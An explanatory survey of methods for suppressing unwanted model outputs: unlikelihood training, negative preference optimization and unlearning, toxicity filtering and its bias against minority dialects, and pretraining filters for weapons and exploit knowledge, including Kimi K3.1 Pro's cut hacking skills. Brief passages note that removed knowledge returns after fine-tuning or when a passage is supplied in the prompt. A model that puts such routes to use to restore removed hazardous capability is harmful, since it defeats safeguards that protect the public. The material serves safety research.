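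Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to fix repetitive and dull text. Language models of the time repeated themselves under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. Continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, one model wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. In greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages, 43% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model's next-word predictions used 11,600 distinct words, while the real text used 18,900.

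The usual fixes changed how a system picks tokens, for example by sampling at random or blocking repeated phrases. Welleck and colleagues argued that the model's probabilities were themselves wrong, largely because of standard training, which gives little weight to which token ranks first and never uses text the model wrote.

### The loss

Standard training minimizes −ln p(x), where x is the token that actually comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training adds a term for each unwanted token c, called a negative candidate:

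loss = −ln p(x) − α Σ ln(1 − p(c))

The added term is zero when the model gives c no probability, 0.69 when p(c) is 0.5, and 4.6 when p(c) is 0.99. The constant α sets the term's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

Welleck and colleagues penalized every token that had already appeared in the passage, except the true next token. This needs no human labels and also discourages very common words, which usually appear somewhere in the preceding text. But the signal is crude, because 49% of words in real text had already appeared among the preceding 128, so many of the penalized tokens would have been good continuations.

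This token-level loss applies only to human-written passages, which rarely contain the loops the model falls into. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a 100-token continuation of a 50-token passage, and the loss penalizes each token that belongs to a phrase the continuation has already used. Because generating text during training is slow, Welleck and colleagues used this version only in a fine-tuning run of 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary updates.

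### Results on Wikipedia text

The main experiment trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. The table gives results on held-out articles. Beam search keeps several promising continuations in parallel (ten here) and returns the most likely one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

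| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Distinct words, greedy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | |

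Repetition fell by a factor of more than seven under greedy decoding, while perplexity rose by about 4%. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary model 82% of the time. They preferred the unlikelihood model 59% of the time when the ordinary model used random sampling and 60% when it used phrase blocking, but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the unlikelihood model 83% and 74% of the time in the same two comparisons.

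Two results in the appendix show drawbacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 20.75 to 15.82. Sequence-level unlikelihood fine-tuning cut repeated sequences from 46% to 4.2%, but it lowered perplexity only to 18.49, about half the improvement. Unlikelihood training also pushed repetition below the human level when the model sampled at random instead of taking its most likely token. Under one common sampling setting, the ordinary model repeated 1.5% of four-word sequences, the model trained with both losses 0.07%, and human writers 0.6%. People repeat names, titles and set phrases for good reasons, and the loss suppressed some of that repetition too.

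Penalizing tokens at random also reduced repetition. When Welleck and colleagues did this to 10% of the tokens in the model's own continuations, the share of repeated sequences fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Greedy continuations were so repetitive that a random choice often picked a repeated token.

### Where the freed probability goes

A model computes a score, or logit, for each token and turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Lowering one probability must therefore raise others, and the gradient of the loss determines how the increase is shared among them.

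If the logit of token i is aᵢ, its probability is exp(aᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Raising the unwanted token's own logit changes p(c) at the rate p(c)(1 − p(c)), and raising another token's logit a_j changes it at the rate −p(c)p(j). The slope of −ln(1 − p(c)) is the slope of p(c) divided by 1 − p(c). One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

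- the unwanted token's logit falls by η p(c)
- every other token's logit rises by η p(c) p(j) / (1 − p(c))

The increases in the other tokens' logits add up to the decrease in the penalized token's logit, and likelier tokens get larger increases. Exact removal of the penalized token would instead leave the other logits unchanged and increase all the remaining probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose the unwanted token has probability 0.5 and three acceptable tokens X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With η = 1, the unwanted token's logit falls by 0.5, and the logits of X, Y and Z rise by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

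| | Before | After one step | Equal scaling to the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.500 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| X | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| Y | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.203 |
| Z | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Odds X:Z | 6:1 | 7.7:1 | 6:1 |

One step sharpens the distribution slightly, but the effect accumulates. If training continues in small steps with this loss alone until the unwanted token's probability falls to 1%, the odds of X over Z reach about 43:1.

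The ordinary loss counteracts this. Suppose real text in the same context continues with token i a fraction f(i) of the time, and the penalty on c applies every time. Setting the average gradient of the combined loss to zero gives p(c) = f(c)/(1 + α), and every other token's probability is f(i) times one common factor. At the optimum, the penalty lowers the probability of c and leaves the odds among the other tokens as they are in the training text. Unlikelihood training therefore changes little besides the probability of c in contexts that ordinary training text also covers, but it sharpens the distribution where only the penalty applies.

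This analysis treats the logits as free variables. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits in every context, so a step that lowers "Portuguese" after one passage also shifts predictions after many others. The size of this effect is hard to predict from theory, so researchers have to measure it.

### Dialogue: copying, overused words and contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the unlikelihood loss to a chat model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. For each fault, they chose which tokens to penalize, how heavily and in which text. One penalty covered phrases copied from earlier in the conversation, and another covered phrases repeated within one reply.

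On one task, a chatbot discussed topics using Wikipedia text. It copied too much, taking 44% of its phrases from the conversation or the source text, compared with 16% for people. Penalizing copying cut this to 23% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%, compared with 0.1% for people, so some of the probability taken from copied phrases went to repeated ones. Penalizing both brought copying to 31% and repetition to 0.9%.

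The penalty on overused words shows more directly where probability moves. Li, Roller and colleagues penalized a word in proportion to how much more often the model used it than people did. They then sorted the vocabulary into four classes by how often people use each word.

| | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | |
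| Ordinary training | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

At α = 10, the medium class gained more than the frequent words lost, and the model used rare words less than before. This matches the gradient's prediction. At α = 1,000, frequent words reached the human rate and the other classes grew almost in proportion, although the rarest words gained least and stayed well below their human share. Perplexity had risen by a quarter at that setting.

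To reduce contradictions, Li, Roller and colleagues used sentence pairs that people had labeled as consistent or contradictory. Ordinary training gave "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running" after a speaker had said they did not like running. Unlikelihood training on the contradictory sentences raised their average perplexity from 12.5 to 248.9, which makes each word about 20 times less likely on average. The perplexity of consistent replies from the same conversation barely changed, from 8.5 to 9.1. But it rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for a noisier group of valid replies, whose consistency was judged only from the labels of the facts they stated.

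Contradictory sentences share most of their words with valid ones, which probably explains the spillover. The spillover doesn't always happen. In a version of the task with full conversations, the perplexity of the same kind of valid reply fell slightly, from 23.3 to 21.5, while the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5.

### Negative preference optimization

Machine unlearning extends the idea from words to knowledge. Developers want a trained model to behave as if it had never read certain material, such as private data, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. They collect examples of this material in a "forget set" and train the model to assign them a lower probability.

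The most direct method, gradient ascent, minimizes ln p(y) for each answer y in the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. This loss has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering an answer's probability long after the answer has become improbable, and eventually the model writes gibberish on every subject.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that stops pushing. They started from DPO, the method of training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred answer:

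loss = (2/β) ln( 1 + (q(y)/p(y))^β )

Here q is the model in training, p is the reference model, and β is a constant that sets how soon the push fades. The gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight,

W = 2 q(y)^β / ( q(y)^β + p(y)^β )

The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the parameters move away from their initial values in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under their loss.

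The unlikelihood loss fits the same scheme, with weight p(c)/(1 − p(c)) for each token. All three methods therefore change the logits in the same proportions at a given token, but they differ in when the change shrinks. None of them controls how the freed probability is divided among the other answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They used a statistical test to compare the result with a model trained without those authors. When the target was 10% of the authors, only negative preference optimization combined with a retain loss passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. When the target was 1%, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then collapsed.

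Unlearning has a different goal from filtering. A model that never read about an author would answer a question about that author with a plausible guess that the original model may have rarely written.

### Retain sets and KL penalties

Lowering the forget set's probability does not protect other answers, so most methods add a term computed on a retain set, a collection of harmless text. The two common terms are a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on that text, and a KL penalty. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives the penalty's usual form, the KL divergence from the reference model averaged over the prompts in the retain set.

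A retain loss raises the probability of the one answer written down for each prompt. A KL penalty keeps the whole distribution over answers close to the reference model's, including the relative frequencies of acceptable answers, so it protects their variety more directly. Both are applied only to prompts in the retain set.

In the TOFU experiments, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while the other loss term removes the facts, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details.

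On the forgotten prompts, where the ordinary loss is absent, likely alternatives gain the most probability, and the retain term does not correct this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. They trained a small Llama model with negative preference optimization to forget, among other things, that a fictional author writes in English. The probability score of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, which counts as success by standard measures. But the probability had moved to a paraphrase, and when asked the question again, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English."

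Their remedy also penalizes the answers the model is currently most likely to give, either token by token or as whole sampled answers. They report better forgetting and retention than earlier methods on three benchmarks. This approach resembles filtering by meaning instead of wording, and it depends on the model's most likely answers being unacceptable. If a harmless answer to a prompt is also likely, the loss would suppress it too.

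### Damage to unrelated and neighboring answers

Reports on unlearning usually show that scores on general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, barely change. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on material closer to what had been forgotten and found much more damage.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Llama 3 8B. They generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances in meaning from the target topics. With all eight methods, accuracy dropped most near the target, and with nearly all of them it recovered with distance. A method that combines gradient ascent with a retain loss was one of two that caused steep drops in accuracy at every distance. The researchers compared two methods across model families, and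 each method's pattern of accuracy drops was nearly the same in every family, so the damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

The same study found that the removal was also too narrow, affecting questions closely related to the benchmark's items much less than the items themselves. A method can thus damage knowledge of harmless biology while leaving dangerous knowledge accessible through differently worded questions. The eight methods did not include negative preference optimization.

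In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) made Mistral 7B unlearn 50 harmful examples about topics such as drugs and weapons, using 817 question-and-answer pairs as the retain set. They then wrote 161 harmless questions around keywords from the harmful examples and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant incomplete text or gibberish.

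| Method | Harmless neighboring questions graded 1 | Average grade on them | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 7.3 | 53.5% |
| Negative preference optimization, retain loss | 31.7% | 3.7 | 53.6% |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss, random answers | 38.5% | 3.5 | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 75.2% | 2.3 | 51.6% |

Negative preference optimization did the least damage, but the model still gave useless answers to nearly a third of the neighboring questions, even though its MMLU score did not change. Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless prompts that would cause failures, and between 82% and 99% of the prompts it found got a grade of 1. Those rates show that many failures exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter one.

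The usual remedy is to add the damaged questions to the retain set. Ko and colleagues took the model trained with gradient ascent and random answers and trained it further on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training repaired its answers to the neighboring questions, but 10% of its answers to the forgotten material became harmful again. Minimizing KL divergence on the failed questions also repaired those answers, but 90% of the answers to the forgotten material became harmful. Repeating the whole unlearning run with failed questions in the retain set kept harmful answers at zero, but a fresh search found new failures each time, and the share of neighboring questions graded 1 went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds.

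A more efficient form of this remedy chooses retained examples by their distance from the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that performance degrades most on the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and samples those examples more often during training. *PreUnlearn* (2026) instead estimates, before any training, how much other knowledge removing a proposed forget set would damage.

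These studies test whether the model still answers correctly or coherently. A model could pass all of these tests even if it had lost most of its alternative phrasings. Detecting that loss would require comparing its benign outputs before and after training.

### Holding the other logits in place

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents another remedy, which acts directly on the gradient to suppress phrases that language models overuse. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text. The method, final token preference optimization, trains on one token at a time. It cuts a story off just before an overused phrase, then lowers the logit of the phrase's first token and raises those of several plausible alternatives until the alternatives lead by a set margin.

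The method keeps every other logit close to its original value by penalizing the squared difference. Paech and colleagues did not use a KL penalty because suppressing a very likely token moves a lot of probability to the rest of the vocabulary. A KL penalty would penalize that necessary movement and push back on tokens unrelated to the phrase. If the other logits stay fixed, so do the odds among those tokens, as under exact filtering.

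The chosen alternatives are an exception. In one run, their logits rose by 1.23 on average, while those of the other tokens fell by 0.26, so an alternative typically became about 4.4 times more likely relative to the other tokens. The method mostly replaces an overused name with a few plausible ones and does less to restore the model's full range of names.

With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned phrases, the method cut their use in Gemma's stories by 83% to 92%. The stories' vocabulary diversity, a combined measure of how many different words and short phrases appear, stayed at 95% to 101% of the original. DPO on the same data cut the phrases by 80% to 82% and reduced diversity to between 74% and 91% of the original. Grades for long stories followed a similar pattern, at 47.5 to 52.3 for the new method, 51.3 for the original model and 26.9 to 36.6 for DPO. Llama 3.3 70B was harder to change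 without damage, so the researchers restricted training to its final layer and removed only 66% of the banned phrases.

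## Detoxifying language models in 2021 and what was lost with the toxicity

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted text. Developers can also delete that text from the training data or steer the model while it writes. Around 2020, the unwanted text that researchers worried about most was toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats. Models of that time produced a lot of it because they learned from loosely sorted web pages and continued whatever text a user typed. Several research groups found ways to reduce it, but two studies in 2021 found that the models also got worse at harmless text, especially text by and about minority groups.

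### Three interventions on one model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A higher score means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not that its toxicity is more severe.

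"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" tested three interventions, two of which were filters. The first deleted every training document that scored above a toxicity threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The second filtered outputs by drawing up to four samples and returning the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier. If none did, it returned the least toxic of the four, so it was threshold rejection with best-of-4 as a fallback.

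The third intervention, PPLM ("plug and play language models"), steers the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. PPLM trains a small classifier to predict toxicity from those states. Before each token, it shifts the states in several small steps toward lower predicted toxicity, with a KL penalty for moving the predictions away from the model's original ones.

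The test used 100,000 openings of English web text, some toxic and some not. The model continued each one 25 times, and the table gives the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Data filter, 85% kept | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 11% | 20% | 56% |
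| Data filter, 22% kept | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The rates look high because they are the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, 44% would correspond to about 2.3% of single continuations being toxic, 17% to 0.7% and 5% to 0.2%.

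The output filter did better than the strictest data filter and needed no retraining of the language model. It was weakest on toxic prompts, where often none of the four samples was acceptable. Its threshold of 0.01 was also very strict for harmless text. Welbl and colleagues calculated how much such a filter would lower the probability of Wikipedia sentences about actors and ethnic groups. The ordinary training loss per token rose by 0.21 to 0.30 with a threshold of 0.01 and by at most 0.01 with a threshold of 0.2. Only rejected sentences contribute to this increase, so the stricter threshold must have rejected many more harmless sentences.

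### Deleting 78% of the data to remove 0.6%

Filtering the training data can in theory give the same distribution over documents as filtering outputs. Welbl and colleagues point out that if a model matched its training data exactly, training a new model on its filtered outputs would be equivalent to filtering the data first.

The strictest filter deleted 78% of C4's documents, and more than 99% of those had scored as more likely harmless than toxic. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, partly because the dataset's creators had already removed pages containing words from a list of slurs and profanities. Removing that 0.6% would move the distribution by 0.006 nats, compared with 1.5 for removing 78%. The filter's threshold was also in a range where the classifier is unsure, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments.

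Filtering made the model worse at predicting text. On documents with a toxicity score below 0.1, which the filter was not meant to affect, the loss rose from 2.30 to 2.47, an increase in perplexity of about 19%. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, it rose from 2.62 to 3.52, and perplexity more than doubled. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to guess its last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, compared with 41.9% for the small unfiltered model.

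Most of this damage came with the last cut, from 57% of the documents to 22%. With 57% kept, the loss on harmless documents was 2.32, almost the same as without a filter, though LAMBADA accuracy had slipped to 43.9%. The last cut lowered toxicity by 15 points on toxic prompts but by only 3 points on non-toxic ones. The mildest filter reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts by more than a third and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points.

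### What human raters found

Automatic toxicity scores had fallen so far that Welbl and colleagues doubted whether further improvements meant anything, so they turned to human raters. For each setting, 49 annotators rated 300 samples, with at least three people rating each one. Their ratings confirmed that the interventions reduced toxicity and, on average, rose and fell with Perspective's scores.

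Raters often disagreed with Perspective about samples it scored above 0.75. They found most of these samples harmless when they came from heavily detoxified models. One, scored 0.90, described a beer brewed with fennel pollen, and another, scored 0.95, advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon. Once a method has removed nearly all the truly toxic text, most of what any imperfect classifier still flags is likely to be flagged by mistake, so a developer who keeps pushing the score down is mainly removing harmless text.

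Those mistakes were more common on some subjects than others. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective flagged. It appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

The raters did not agree closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions did not specify how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of crime, or a text that quotes an insult in order to object to it.

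Raters also scored how well the samples read. Grammar and comprehensibility scored 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 in every setting, and consistency with the prompt ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, against 0.92 for the unfiltered model. Someone reading the samples one at a time would have noticed hardly any difference, even though the model now handled a narrower range of text well and predicted ordinary text only as well as a much smaller model.

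### Who lost most

Welbl and colleagues tested for narrowing by comparing how much the loss rose on different kinds of text. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After data filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among the four ethnic groups in the test, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

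They also tested tweets in African-American English and in what researchers call White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already predicted the African-American tweets worse, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for the White-aligned ones, probably because only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones.

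The classifier's scores for the model's own text were skewed in the same direction. When the unfiltered model continued these tweets, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 72% of African-American prompts and 59% of White-aligned ones. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. These averages rest on only 100 samples each and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so a small real difference remains possible, but they don't support a large one.

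In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, and another was PPLM. A third, which they called filtering, was best-of-10 sampling, which drew ten continuations and returned the least toxic.

The fourth method was GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses a second, smaller language model to estimate, for each candidate token, the chance that the text stays non-toxic if that token comes next. GeDi raises this estimate to a power ω and multiplies the token's probability by the result. This is exponential tilting applied one token at a time, with the logarithm of the estimate as the reward and ω in place of 1/β.

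The test text paired non-toxic tweets in African-American English with White-aligned versions of the same tweets, so that dialect was the main difference between the two sets. Another set had 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities.

Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's steering strength, ω. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Under the strongest steering, it was nearly 400 times as high. GeDi's default of ω = 30 made perplexity almost infinite, so they used 0.3 when comparing GeDi with other methods.

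The methods learned from comments but were tested on tweets, which explains part of the general increase in perplexity. This mismatch would raise perplexity on mainstream tweets too, so it explains the factor of 2.1 better than it explains the gap between groups.

Crowdworkers compared GPT-2's continuations of 100 half-tweets with and without each of four detoxification methods. All four methods made the text less toxic, but all except fine-tuning also made it less fluent. More than 80% of the judgments rated GeDi's text less on topic than plain GPT-2's. The detoxified text was consistently worse on prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi for topicality only half as often on those prompts as on prompts in White-aligned English.

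### How biased labels reach harmless text

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the set of labeled comments from which all four methods learned what toxicity is. In such data, the toxic label correlates with dialect and with the names of minority groups. Some of the correlation comes from annotators who are unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. The rest comes from sampling: a large share of real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

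Each method passes on the correlation differently. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments gives the model little text with those words or in that dialect, so it forgets them along with the toxicity. PPLM, GeDi and best-of-10 push the output away from text the classifier scores as toxic, and data filtering removes such text from the training data.

Stronger steering made things so much worse because GeDi raises the estimated probability that a continuation is non-toxic to the power ω. Suppose two continuations are harmless, but one has an estimated 0.99 chance of being non-toxic and the other has 0.80 because it mentions a minority. Steering shifts the odds toward the first by a factor of 1.24 at ω = 1 and about 600 at ω = 30. A small bias in the labels can then almost eliminate a subject that nobody meant to remove.

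With a pass/fail filter, bias in the toxicity scores hurts only the harmless text that it pushes past the threshold, as happened in C4 with a threshold of 0.05. Any threshold will still wrongly exclude some text, and that text will more often be by or about minorities.

Xu and colleagues feared that speakers of African-American English would have to change how they write to get useful answers. They also cited Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. They preferred better labels as a remedy, but noted that more careful annotation costs more and that the methods then available for training on biased data worked imperfectly.

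### From filtering tone to filtering knowledge

Basic filtering of training data has since become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model released in November 2026, describes removing sexually explicit material and personal data from the pretraining text, and leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to a future model. Developers now deal with insults mostly after pretraining, when they train the model to be an assistant. Research on data filtering has shifted to removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

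In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest why filtering pretraining data may work better for removing knowledge than for removing toxicity. Toxicity, they propose, is a tendency that a model can display without knowing anything precise, and a model may need some exposure to toxic text to recognize and avoid it. Earlier in 2025, two other groups had found that models pretrained without harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. A 2021 result also hints at this. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on their model's hidden states, and its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.73 with data filtering, down from 0.78 without it. Detailed scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small share of documents, and without them a model has little from which to rebuild it.

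O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter deleted any document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final phase of training, which used a richer mix of scientific text. A variant passed the documents flagged in that phase to a trained classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so a keyword list alone removes much harmless biology.

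The filtered models scored at chance on biothreat-related questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text did not undo the effect, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps.

O'Brien and colleagues tested unrelated abilities with the 53 of MMLU's 57 exam subjects that don't overlap with the filtered material, two tests of everyday common sense, and LAMBADA. They saw no noticeable loss on any of these. In 2021, the strictest toxicity filter had lowered LAMBADA scores by 15 points, but that filter deleted 78% of the documents and cut across every subject, while this one deleted about 8% and stayed close to one subject. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much data may still change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. The models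 also weren't trained for conversation, so the results don't show how filtering affects the variety of a chat assistant's answers.

Anthropic tried a similar filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a four-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost 33% of its lead over chance. Scores on MMLU, coding and ordinary prose held up. That is reassuring about distant subjects, but a filter with a modest effect on its target is also less likely to do damage elsewhere.

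### Damage near the boundary

The 2021 studies found that detoxification most harmed models' handling of harmless text that resembled toxic text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, designed their experiments to test for the same kind of harm. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to preserve.

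Rathi and Radford's main change was to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. An article on farming may contain one sentence about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. They trained a classifier to label each token using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. They then filtered only the medical tokens, in one of two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder.

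Experiments on models of 521 million parameters compared token filtering with document filtering, deleting between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering.

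Token filtering reduced the largest models' scores on two medical tests to about chance. It slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities, and answers to general instructions did not get noticeably worse. The loss therefore seems to shrink quickly as subjects get further from the targeted one, as it did for most of the unlearning methods in *RippleBench*.

Within the filtered subject, however, the filtered models handle harmless requests as badly as harmful ones. Their answers to users' everyday health questions were often repetitive, irrelevant or fluent but wrong. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that lacks the knowledge does not automatically decline to answer, so Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse health questions while answering general ones. The models trained with token removal refused health questions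 twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions on the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They see this as a weakness in a model that anyone can download, since an attacker can supply the passage. They suggest it could be useful in a model that runs only on a company's servers, because the company could restore some of the lost knowledge for trusted users alone by connecting a specialist database.

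### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned from the start to let anyone download the model, so it could not be recalled later. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at writing working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take over a computer) during training, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training mix and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

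Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
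| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason is that they came late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford filtered from the first token. Another is that exploiting a program draws on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and which improved a great deal, so hacking is harder to filter out than knowledge of a particular virus.

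Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi site reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. These figures compare the released model only with its predecessor and competitors. To measure any effect of the cuts on these abilities, Moonshot would have to run the same tests on the version trained without them, as it did for exploits.

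General coding is also only fairly distantly related to writing exploits. The closest harmless work is defensive, such as searching old code for flaws before an attacker finds them, which Moonshot gives as a reason for releasing the model openly. Any side effect of the cuts would most likely show up in that defensive work, which neither of the two coding scores measures.

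## Preference optimization and the variety of answers

Data filtering limits what a model learns. Preference optimization comes later, once the model writes answers good enough to compare. It applies exponential tilting to a real model, which makes harmful answers rarer because people rate them poorly. It also shifts the odds among harmless answers, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much variety this removes.

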